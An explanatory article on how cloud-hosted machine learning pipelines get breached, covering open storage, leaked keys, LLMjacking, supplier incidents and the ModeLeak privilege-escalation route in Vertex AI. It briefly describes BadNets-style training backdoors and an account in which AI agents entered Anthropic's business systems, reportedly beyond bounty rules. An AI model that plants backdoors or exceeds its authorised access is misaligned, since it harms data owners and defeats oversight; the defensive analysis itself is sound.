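# Cloud-hosted machine learning pipelines as an attack surface: how a breach can expose models and training data

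## What a cloud machine learning pipeline contains and who controls each part

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network. Machine learning came to depend on it because few organisations own enough of the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), needed to train a large model. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others therefore sell machine learning as a service (MLaaS). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines MLaaS as cloud platforms where customers train, fine-tune, evaluate or query models without managing the underlying hardware. The pipeline is the series of steps from raw data to a model that answers requests. In a cloud, each step leaves files on hardware that another company owns and that other customers, or tenants, may be using at the same time.

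A report of a breach in such a pipeline may describe a theft, in which a company confirms that someone copied its data. It may also describe something other than theft, such as researchers demonstrating that a flaw would let them in or a scan finding files open to anyone.

A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on patient notes is a useful example because several research groups have published details of similar work. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *MedSlice*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama models to find particular sections in clinical notes. They used 487 notes from 157 breast cancer patients and one virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, set up to meet HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their largest model had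 8 billion weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and took an hour to fine-tune. Karacan, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays*, did similar work with intensive-care notes and a Llama model of 70 billion weights. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the 70-billion-weight model in a large public cloud.

### From the storage bucket to the logs

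A program exports the notes from the hospital's records system to a storage bucket, a named container for files in cloud storage with its own access rules. The program signs in with a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. The labels, the correct answers from which the model learns, are stored with the notes. Labeling takes skilled workers' time. In the Dana-Farber study, two nurse practitioners each marked up 653 notes, and a group discussed 125 of them because the two versions differed too much. The provider runs the disks and the storage software. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model*, the terms set by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the customer classifies the data, chooses the encryption options and sets the permissions.

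A data scientist explores the notes in a notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code, on a machine that the provider supplies on request. The notebook runs under an identity that Amazon calls an execution role. According to AWS's *Permissions* guidance for companies that build machine learning platforms, this role needs access to the stored data and permission to start processing, training and tuning jobs. The sample policy also lets it pass a role to each job. Whoever takes over the notebook can therefore read the notes and start jobs that process them on other machines.

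The training job runs in a container, a packaged program that shares the operating system kernel of its host. The platform starts the container on GPU machines and shuts them down when the job ends. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI–Created Tracking Entities*, the record of a job on SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform, points to the container image, the source of each stream of input data, the destination of the finished model and the place for checkpoints. An intruder who can read only that record therefore learns where all of these are stored. The job runs with the permissions of an execution role. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* describes the permissions in the ready-made policy for new roles as "fairly broad". The policy allows certain actions on storage buckets with "sagemaker" in their names and lets the role list every bucket in the account.

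The training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, to a storage bucket so that a hardware fault does not waste the whole run. CoreWeave, a cloud company that mainly rents out graphics processors (GPUs) for AI work, tells customers to checkpoint regularly because it may take a faulty machine out of service. It leaves customers to clean up their stored files, and old checkpoints can easily remain there after everyone has forgotten the job.

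The trained model goes into the model registry, where the platform keeps versions of models before they go into use. The provider runs the registry, and the hospital decides who may publish to it. One ready-made AWS policy allows a job's role to read data in storage, publish model packages and write logs, so a single identity has access to the beginning, middle and end of the pipeline.

The model moves from the registry to a serving endpoint, a network address that takes a clinician's prompt and returns the model's answer. The provider runs the machine behind it. On Google's managed platform, the serving container has its own account by default, and Google Cloud tells customers to rely on that account only to read the model's files. Unless the customer has replaced it with a more powerful account, an attacker who takes it over gains much less than one who takes over the platform's default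 service agent, which has access to Cloud Storage and to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

The last part of the pipeline is its logs. In May 2026 Amazon added a function to SageMaker HyperPod, its service for large clusters, that records the requests and responses of live endpoints in a bucket. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports data capture for inference workloads* (2026) recommends using the records for audits, evaluation and further fine-tuning. For the hospital, this means that text about current patients that a clinician pasted into a prompt is stored again, perhaps in a second bucket that different people can read.

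### What an intruder can take, and how large it is

The things worth stealing from this pipeline are the raw notes, the labels, the weights, the checkpoints, the prompts and outputs, the access keys and the adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) adds audit logs and gradients, the corrections that machines exchange during training. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which organizes research on language models sold as cloud services, adds the developer's standing instructions to the model, the model's behaviour and paid computing time. Neither inventory includes access keys, the strings of characters a program uses to prove its identity, although one key may give access to everything else.

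A model's size depends partly on how many bits store each weight. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. Karacan and colleagues stored theirs at 4 bits, which cut the memory for the weights to roughly 35 GB and let the whole model fit on one 80 GB GPU.

The adapter is far smaller, and the arithmetic follows from how low-rank adaptation (LoRA) works. The method, as *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) sets it out, freezes an original weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

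*W*₀ + *BA*

where *B* is a *d*-by-*r* matrix, *A* is an *r*-by-*k* matrix and the rank *r* is small. The correction has *r*(*d* + *k*) weights. For a matrix of 8192 by 8192 and a rank of 16 that is 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 weights, against 67 million in the matrix itself. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) reports a rank-16 adapter on four matrices in the attention part of each layer, the part that relates words to one another. With the same arrangement in a model of 80 layers there are 320 corrections and about 84 million weights, or 168 MB at 2 bytes each. Models with narrower matrices need less. Karacan and colleagues attached adapters to the other large matrices in each layer as well, which makes the file bigger.

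Anyone can download Llama's base weights, so the adapter is the only secret part of this hospital's model. A company that trained its own 70-billion-weight model would have 140 GB to guard. Dana-Farber's 487 training notes are even smaller than the adapter. They averaged 1,789 tokens (words or pieces of words), which at about four characters per token comes to about 3.5 MB in total, a forty-thousandth of the size of the base model. A network monitor has some chance of noticing a 140 GB transfer but very little chance of noticing one of a few megabytes.

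Security engineers classify harm to pipeline assets by the property that is lost. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read an asset, integrity means that only they can alter it, and availability means that they can use it when they need it. Reading and altering an asset require separate permissions, and unauthorised reading causes different harm from unauthorised alteration.

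| Asset | Size in the example | If an intruder reads it | If an intruder alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient notes | 3.5 MB for 487 notes | Patients' histories are out | The model learns from false records |
| Labels | Smaller than the notes | Clinicians' marking work is out | The model learns wrong answers |
| Base weights | 140 GB | No loss if public, a heavy one if private | Every adapter built on them is affected |
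| Adapter | 168 MB | The hospital's own version of the model is out | Answers to clinicians change |
| Checkpoints | 168 MB or more each; at least 140 GB if all weights are trained | An earlier version of the model is out | A restarted job carries on from bad weights |
| Prompts and outputs | A few kilobytes each | Details of current patients are out | A clinician acts on a wrong answer |
| Access keys | Under a kilobyte | Whatever the key opens is open | The hospital's own programs lose access |

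Roles often combine permission to read, write and delete files. Amazon's sample policy for giving a SageMaker role access to particular buckets grants all three in a single statement. An attacker with that role can compromise the files' confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an investigator who finds evidence of reading cannot assume that the files are unchanged.

### Who answers for what

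The hospital could have bought the same capability in other forms, each of which would have divided the work differently between the hospital and the provider.

| | Rented virtual machine | Managed platform | GPU cloud with managed cluster | Inference API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, host software | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system under the work | Customer | Provider issues images; customer must keep to the latest | Provider issues images; customer picks the moment to install them | Provider |
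| Training and serving code | Customer | Customer, on the provider's containers or its own | Customer | Provider |
| Weights | Customer | Customer, for models it trains | Customer | Provider |
| Who may use the service, and with what data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Providers call the arrangement shared responsibility. Amazon's version distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. For example, Amazon patches the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer patches the operating system inside its rented machine and everything it installed there. A managed platform takes over some of this work. Google Cloud publishes new container and machine images as vulnerabilities come to light, but a customer whose service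 still runs an old image has to move it to a new one.

CoreWeave is responsible for everything up to and including the node, a single working server with its GPUs, drivers and network connection. The customer is responsible for whatever it schedules on top. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* also makes the customer responsible for the guest operating system on virtual servers, and solely responsible for client-side data. For GPU clouds run by NVIDIA's partner companies, NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* adds a third party, the end user, who is responsible for user authentication. The hospital's clinicians would be the end users if an outside firm built the application.

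With an inference API, the customer sends text to someone else's model and gets text back. Researchers at Stanford worked this way in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, after signing agreements under HIPAA with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They removed names, birth dates and record numbers by pattern-matching, but did not fully de-identify the notes. The hospital system's gateways passed requests for OpenAI's models to Microsoft's cloud and those for Anthropic's to Amazon's. A customer in this position holds no model weights that a breach could expose, but every request sends its notes outside its own systems, to servers that may be run by a different company from the one that developed the model.

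The customer decides who has access under all four arrangements. Microsoft makes the customer responsible for identity and access in every deployment model, and NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) leaves the customer to set access policies and secure data even where the provider runs the whole application. The NSA also warns that duties vary so much among such services that organisations must work them out for each one they use.

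*AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, covers AI systems in general. It requires exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into disclosing personal data. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility, the platform provider for keeping tenants apart, the application's developer for the access controls, and the organisation using the chatbot for having classified the data properly. CoSAI expects each party to blame another without such an assignment, which seems right. But the rule is hard to follow even within the framework, where the summary matrix marks every layer of rented infrastructure as customer-owned in one row and provider-managed in the next.

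Having a duty to protect data is also different from being able to read it. Amazon controls the layer beneath every virtual machine it rents out, and whoever controls that layer can ordinarily read the machine's memory. CoreWeave states that it accesses customer data only as needed for critical operations, which limits its conduct but implies that it can access the data.

### Where one party has to trust another

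Zhou and colleagues map the risks by trust boundaries, the lines between parties that have reason to distrust one another. The first boundary is between the client and the interface. An outsider who can query the hospital's endpoint can influence it only through prompts, and can learn from it only through the text it returns, sometimes the probabilities behind that text, and the response time. A second boundary separates tenants. Serving software processes requests from several customers together and reuses stored intermediate results to save work, so one customer's requests can change how quickly another's finish, and the timing may leak information.

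Most research on models assumes an honest provider, and so avoids the boundary between customer and provider. The hospital hands over its data and receives the provider's claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made outsourced training a security question by treating the trainer as a possible attacker. The user sends off a network's design and training data, and accepts the trained network if it scores well enough on examples the user kept aside. The paper showed that a trainer can pass this check and still return a network with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a sign the trainer chose. Customers have few defences of their own at this boundary, because every cryptographic or hardware protection that Zhou and colleagues assessed needs the provider's cooperation.

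The last boundary on the map separates the provider from its suppliers. Training text, checkpoints, adapters and software libraries all come from suppliers, as did the Llama weights that the hospital's work began with. Zhou and colleagues draw another boundary inside the prompt, separating the developer's instructions, the user's words and any outside documents. The danger there is that the model will treat a document as an instruction.

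The map starts from a model in service and excludes general cloud security unrelated to serving, so the hospital's bucket and notebook have no boundary of their own. An intruder who signs in with a stolen key crosses none of the map's five boundaries, because the provider's systems authenticate the intruder as the hospital.

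## Open storage, stolen keys and breached suppliers

Attackers can get into a pipeline without exploiting a flaw in the cloud platform. They can use a stolen key, a storage bucket left open to the public, or a cluster's control panel put on the internet without a login. They can also breach a supplier that holds a copy of the data or a key to it. In all these cases the platform works as configured, so the cloud provider has nothing to patch. Whoever chose the settings or issued the key has to fix the problem.

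### Storage left open

A storage service checks each request for a file against the bucket's access rules. A rule specifies who may list, read, write or delete which files. It can grant access to one service account, to anyone with an account at that cloud, or to anyone at all. Many organisations make buckets public to host websites and open datasets. Private files are exposed when someone puts them in a public bucket, or makes a private bucket public for a single download and forgets to reverse the change. The exposure is much worse if outsiders can also list the files, because they can then find and copy everything in the bucket instead of having to guess each file's exact name. Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023, so if a newer bucket there is public, someone has usually removed the block.

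In October 2026, researchers at the news outlet Cybernews described a public bucket in Microsoft's Azure cloud owned by 302.ai, an intermediary that gives its customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. The bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 TB, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Images, videos and audio took up roughly 22 TB. The rest included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts, the models' answers, timestamps and costs. Some logs contained home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed in themselves. Over 26,000 compressed archives held further conversations and their attachments, and other documents dealt with research on developing language models.

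Cybernews could not establish why the bucket was open, though its researchers thought it was probably an accident. The data went offline after they contacted 302.ai. They found no evidence that anyone malicious had accessed or downloaded the files, but that does not prove nobody did. An outsider can tell that a bucket is open but not who else has read it, and the owner can find out only if it was keeping access logs at the time. The case therefore counts as an exposure rather than a theft. The companies that develop the models were not breached, so a business that had examined only their security would have overlooked 302.ai, which was storing its chats.

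A bucket can also stay private and leak through a shareable link. Azure calls its version a shared access signature. The link contains the address of the files, the permissions it grants, its scope, its expiry date and a signature, which in simplified form is

signature = HMAC(*k*; permissions, scope, expiry)

Here *k* is the storage account's secret key, and HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can produce without *k*. When someone opens the link, the storage service recomputes the signature from the listed terms. If the two signatures match, it grants the access those terms describe. An employee who has *k* can make such a link on a laptop, and Azure keeps no record of it, so an administrator has no list of the links in circulation. Cancelling one link means replacing *k*, which cancels every other link signed with it.

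Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of private data through a link on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they offered image-recognition models for download. The link opened the entire storage account instead of just the models' folder. The exposed data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also granted full control, so a visitor could have deleted files or replaced the models that the public was downloading. It first appeared in July 2020, and in October 2021 the team renewed it until 2051. Hillai Ben-Sasson and Ronny Greenberg of the security company Wiz found the exposure in 2023. Wiz reported it in June, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later. Microsoft said that the link had exposed no customer data, and neither company reported a theft.

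All three settings can be fixed simply by limiting the link to one folder, making it read-only and having it expire within days. Azure also offers links signed on behalf of a named user instead of with the account key. These last no more than seven days, and an administrator can revoke them without replacing that key.

Databases need to be secured separately from storage buckets because they usually have their own network address and login. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, that accepted connections without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including plain-text chat histories and secret keys. Anyone who connected had full control of the database and could alter the records as well as read them. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz contacted the company. The researchers had found the database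 within minutes by checking DeepSeek's public internet addresses, so others could have found it first, but nobody has confirmed a theft.

The hospital's equivalent would be the logs of its live endpoint, which engineers may see as a debugging tool rather than a store of patient data.

### Control panels without a login

An exposed control panel lets an outsider use the machines as well as access their files. The best-documented case involves Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, which companies use to train and serve models. A Ray cluster has a head machine with a dashboard and an interface where engineers submit programs for the cluster to run. For years the interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run their own programs on the cluster, which is known as remote code execution.

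The security firm Bishop Fox reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability in 2023, along with several other flaws. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed the others but disputed this one. Anyscale argues that Ray is designed to run the code it receives and was meant for tightly controlled networks, not to be exposed to the internet, so operators are responsible for preventing unauthorised access. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities still lists the missing login, CVE-2023-48022, as disputed.

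By default the dashboard accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Operators often change that setting so that colleagues can reach the cluster remotely, which leaves only a firewall to keep the public out. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a series of attacks on such clusters, which had begun by September 2023 and which it named ShadowRay. The attackers installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' processors. Oligo also found that the compromised machines held database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The attackers could also reach models and datasets, but Oligo documented only the mining and exposed credentials in detail, not the resale of model weights.

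The attacks had grown by November 2025, when Oligo reported a second campaign. This time the attackers used captured clusters to search for others and spread to them automatically. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. That count is best read as an upper limit on possible victims, because some operators put their own login in front of Ray and some servers may be decoys.

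Anyscale reasonably argues that a service built to run any program it receives should not be on the open internet, with or without a password. But operators have exposed Ray to the internet despite the company's warnings, and a login would have protected many of those who got their network settings wrong. Anyscale has since addressed some of the criticism. In 2024 it released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the outside, and Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, added token authentication, which is off by default.

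Defenders can first keep the cluster on a private network and turn on token authentication, then narrow the cluster's permissions. Jobs run with whatever identity the operator has given the cluster, so if that identity can read every bucket in the account, an attacker who gets in through one open port can read them all too.

### Keys stolen for computing time

A service accepts an access key from anyone who presents it. There is usually no second check, such as a code sent to a phone, because no person is present to enter the code. Keys leak when developers paste them into shared code, store them in job settings or send them to a support desk. Criminals want them partly because access to large language models is expensive and easy to resell.

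Security researchers call this trade LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes how criminals make money from it. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), which reports on the same findings, describes a pattern in which attackers steal credentials or take over signed-in sessions. Some groups specialise in gaining access, which they pass to others who sell it on. The buyers send their prompts through an underground gateway, and the victim's account pays for the answers.

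Mandiant dealt with several such incidents in 2026, at organisations in finance, retail, technology and transport across North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access, according to Mandiant figures reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Because these organisations called in specialists, their incidents were likely costlier than most. Their final losses may be lower than the charges, since a provider may agree to write off part of a bill.

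The key's permissions determine what else the thief gets. The narrowest keys only let the holder send prompts to one model. On some inference services, a key used to send prompts can also manage uploaded training files and fine-tuned models unless the customer restricts it. A cloud key may give even broader access. A criminal who buys a key to use GPUs also gets the patient notes if the key has the same permissions as the hospital's notebook. A buyer with no use for medical records can resell the key to someone who wants them.

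Theft of computing time is also much easier to notice than theft of data. A bill of $100,000 in a day sets off any sensible spending alert. Large clouds commonly charge about nine cents per gigabyte for data leaving them, so copying out a 140 GB model adds about $13, and a few megabytes of notes well under a cent. A company that discovers a hijacked key through its bill should therefore also check its storage logs, starting from the first day the thief could have had the key.

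Spending limits reduce the bill from a stolen key but don't protect the data. Keys that expire within hours are worth less to a reseller, and keys that work only from the owner's network are hard to use elsewhere. Using separate identities for calling models and for reading training data prevents a thief who steals a key for one from using it for the other.

### Suppliers that hold data or keys

A company can manage its own keys well and still lose them through a supplier. Braintrust sells software for monitoring AI applications, and its customers give it the keys they use to pay for models. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) recounts that on 4 May 2026 the company discovered suspicious activity and found that someone had entered one of its AWS accounts. SecurityWeek reported that the account probably gave the attackers access to customers'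 keys. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its own credentials and advised every customer to replace the keys they used with Braintrust.

The harm from a supplier breach depends largely on what the supplier had been given. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, which provided usage statistics to OpenAI. OpenAI told its users that the data included limited profile information, but no chats, API requests, passwords or keys. Mixpanel held nothing that would have let the attacker start a job or open a storage bucket.

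Companies that run or fine-tune other firms' models need much more than that. The best-documented example so far is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers.

#### The two breaches at Fireworks

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company said that the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Evaluation jobs test how well a model answers. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and customers had stored API keys and access tokens in them. Fireworks said at that point that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. By mid-November it had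 still not explained how the intruder obtained its credentials.

The second breach came through an outside cloud provider that rented Fireworks its research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day the intruder went through the provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there that "led to additional customer data impact", according to the Fireworks notice quoted by Greig. The breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to an unnamed person cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Fireworks itself has not given a number.

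Fireworks customers had no contract with that outside cloud and may not have known it was involved. The usual division of responsibility between customer and provider does not cover it. The attack also passed through development machines, which companies often guard less closely than the systems that serve customers. If no customer data had been reachable from those machines, Fireworks would have lost only some computing time and perhaps some of its own code.

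On 9 November Fireworks published a fuller account, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), in Chinese, gives the most detailed summary. The intruder had reached billing addresses, invoices, account balances and descriptive information about customers' resources, such as resource names and creation dates. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers. For a small number of customers, the intruder had also reached secrets, datasets and what Fireworks called "incomplete models".

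That last phrase could mean that training had not finished or that the intruder got only some of the files. In the first case, the intruder has checkpoints, which run and may perform nearly as well as the final version. In the second, the missing weights could make the rest useless. David's summary and the Chinese-language summary both refer to incomplete or unfinished weights, so they do not show which meaning is correct.

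Bloomberg's report attributes the access to secrets, datasets and incomplete models to the first breach. If so, datasets had already been accessed when Fireworks said, truthfully at the time, that it had no evidence of this. Early notices describe what investigators have found in the logs so far. Customers who took this one as an all-clear had no reason to replace keys or warn people for about a month.

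Fireworks found no effect on its live inference service, its Training SDK (a toolkit customers use to write their own training programs) or a product called Nexus. According to 杨, these keep no customer data by default, and Fireworks has seen no evidence that prompts or outputs leaked from them. A service that deletes prompts after answering has no archive for an intruder to copy, whereas a fine-tuning dataset has to remain in storage at least until the job ends, and often stays there longer.

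Fireworks replaced the affected credentials and service accounts. It also removed permissions that accounts did not need, closed network paths between systems and restricted access to storage, which suggests that these controls had been too loose. It disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch inference and for training on stored datasets, and moved some training jobs into a separate environment. It reported that the intruder had not got back into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

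Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that sells hijacked access to language models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this attribution is the company's own, and Bloomberg reported that it covered only the first breach. If the attribution is right, customers lost their datasets to a group whose main business was reselling computing time.

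#### What happened to Fireworks' customers

Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort chats by subject for a feature called Insights. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on the evening of 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion checked the data and found only artificial test data. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks reported that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which contained transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. Notion told the affected customers the next day.

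Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. For the vast majority of those, the transcripts had no label showing who had written them or which workspace they came from, and they left out the results of any tools the AI had used. Removing the labels was a useful precaution because it took effect before the theft, whereas deleting the data on 4 November could only prevent later copying. But a chat can still identify its author if the author mentions a name, a project or a password, so Notion advised affected customers to treat the text as exposed and replace any credentials they had pasted into it.

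The coding tool Cursor suffered more, because the stolen data included a key that let the attacker copy training data. Cursor had issued Fireworks this key to a storage bucket containing traces, which are records of what its coding agents had done for users. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and Cursor had permission to train models on them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* confirms that the attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket.

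The key allowed only reading, so the attacker could not alter the traces used as training data. But a few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there reached archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of those credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store from which Cursor's users install add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

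Cursor says that under 0.05% of users had traces exposed and under 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Even a few exposed credentials matter when preparing training data, because a filter that removes nearly every password still misses some, and an attacker may need only one. Cursor has since extended its scanning for secrets to more of its internal data. Where it can, it also restricts suppliers' keys so that they work only from the intended network.

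Uber had built a cloud environment for its supplier, and David recounts that on 7 October the attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence records without setting off Uber's alerts. An alert designed to catch unknown accounts would not respond to a known one. Fireworks told Uber two days later, and Uber cut its connections. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Uber had found no misuse of the data by the time it wrote to those affected. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that over 149,000 people were affected.

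All three customers traced their losses to Fireworks, but David cautions that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused them.

#### Contractors who make training data

Developers also send confidential work to firms that recruit people to write, label and grade training examples. These firms may hold the examples before the developer does, along with instructions that reveal what a future model is supposed to learn. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest such firms, had kept project documents for Meta, Google and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them. This was the same kind of exposure as Microsoft's, on a smaller scale.

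Mercor hires specialists to produce training data for AI developers. In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that the company had confirmed a security incident connected to LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to many companies' models. Someone had published altered versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials from the machines they ran on. An extortion group claimed to hold a large quantity of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm the group's account of what it had taken.

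#### Prompts with marked secrets

Customers normally learn of a leak at a supplier when the supplier tells them. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tried to detect leaks without waiting for a notice. According to the summary in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the company's researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a canary credential, which opens nothing of value but alerts its owner when someone tries it. Because the markers were unique, the researchers could match a visit or login to the prompt it came from.

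Third parties visited the addresses and used the AWS credentials. Dragos reported evidence of three causes: compromised providers, poor handling of private data, and companies in inference marketplaces reading customers' prompts without authorisation. In these marketplaces, an intermediary passes each request to one of several firms that run the model.

Use of the credentials is stronger evidence that someone read the prompt than visits to the addresses. Many automated systems open any link they find, to check it for malicious content or to fetch the page for a model, so an address can be visited without anyone reading the prompt. Trying an AWS credential is more deliberate, although some security scanners test the keys they find to see whether they still work. Either way, text that the customer meant for one service had gone somewhere the customer had not agreed to. In a marketplace, the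 marker identifies the prompt but not necessarily which of the companies that handled it leaked it.

A customer can copy the method on a small scale. A hospital could put a canary credential in an invented patient note and store that note with the real ones at each supplier, using a different credential for each supplier. If the alarm never went off, that would not prove that the notes were safe, since a thief may take them without trying the credential.

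#### An intrusion that reached no weights

Not every breach at an AI company reaches its models. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. eSecurity Planet reported that month in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that Anthropic had accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept to the standards of security research.

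Both accounts are compatible with a separation between the systems that hold salaries and those that hold model weights, but they do not establish how strong that separation is. Cathedral's announcement concerned the business systems, and nobody has described an attempt to reach the models from them. In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services.

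## Excess permissions inside managed machine learning platforms

A managed platform reads data, starts machines and saves models for its customer, using permissions granted to service accounts. When a data scientist at the hospital starts a training job, the storage service checks the permissions of the job's service account, not those of the data scientist. Anyone who can start a job or change its code may therefore reach files that their own login could not open.

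### How a job gets its credentials

SpecterOps' *Managed Identity Attack Paths, Part 1* (2022) urges Azure customers to attach an identity to a program instead of putting a key in its code, so that there is no key to leak. The other large clouds offer the same arrangement, which works in four steps:

1. The platform, or the person starting the job, attaches a service account to the machine.
2. The program on the machine asks the metadata service for a credential. This is an internal address that gives a machine information about itself.
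3. The metadata service returns a token, a temporary credential that on Google Cloud usually lasts an hour.
4. The program sends the token with each request for a file, and the storage service checks what the service account may do.

The metadata service gives a token to any program on the machine that sends a correctly formatted request, including code that an intruder has added to the job. A stolen token soon expires, so it is less dangerous than a stolen permanent key, but an intruder who still controls the machine can request a new one.

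Suppose that a person's own login has the set of permissions *U*, that the job's service account has the set *S*, and that the token works only for the set *T*, known as its scope. A person who can start a job with code of their own choosing can in effect use

*U* ∪ (*S* ∩ *T*)

which is everything in *U* plus whatever is in both *S* and *T*. If the account can open one bucket, permission to start a job adds that bucket. If it can open every bucket in the account, the same permission adds them all. Security engineers call the gain privilege escalation, and they call a program that lends its authority to someone with less a confused deputy.

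Cloud users generally need a second permission to run a job under a particular service account. Google calls this acting as the account, and Amazon calls it passing a role. This check does little to limit access if the platform supplies a powerful account by default and does not require the second permission.

### ModeLeak: two routes through Vertex AI

In November 2024, Unit 42 described two flaws of this kind in Vertex AI, Google's managed machine learning platform, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The researchers worked in their own test project. A project is Google Cloud's unit for grouping a customer's files, machines and permissions. Vertex AI runs jobs and models in other projects that Google manages for the customer, and service accounts link these to the customer's own project.

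Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes an attack that began with a custom job, which runs a container supplied by the customer. The researchers put their own code in the container and found that it ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, an account that Google creates and manages. In the customer's project, this account could create, read, write and delete storage buckets, read every BigQuery table and list all the service accounts. The researchers needed only permission to create custom jobs. At the hospital, a contractor with that permission but no access to the patient notes could have read the notes, changed the labels and deleted the checkpoints.

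Through the job, the researchers also downloaded container images from internal Google repositories that their original account could not open. They could not determine how much more they might have reached.

The other flaw affected deployed models. A deployed model comes with a container that runs it, so whoever supplies the model can also supply code. The researchers deployed an altered model, and its code ran under the account that Vertex AI used for serving. This account could not create, change or delete anything in the serving clusters, but it could view the other models deployed from the same project, including other teams' models, and download their container images. It could also copy the storage buckets where Vertex AI kept the files of every deployed model.

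Those buckets contained adapters from fine-tuned language models. Google's console had greyed out the export button for these models, but the serving account could still read the adapter files.

An attacker would not have needed a login at the victim's company. In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker uploads an altered model to a public site and waits for a data scientist to deploy it beside the company's own models. Google advises using the default serving account only to read model files. This reduces the risk to patient data but would not prevent this theft, which required only permission to read those files.

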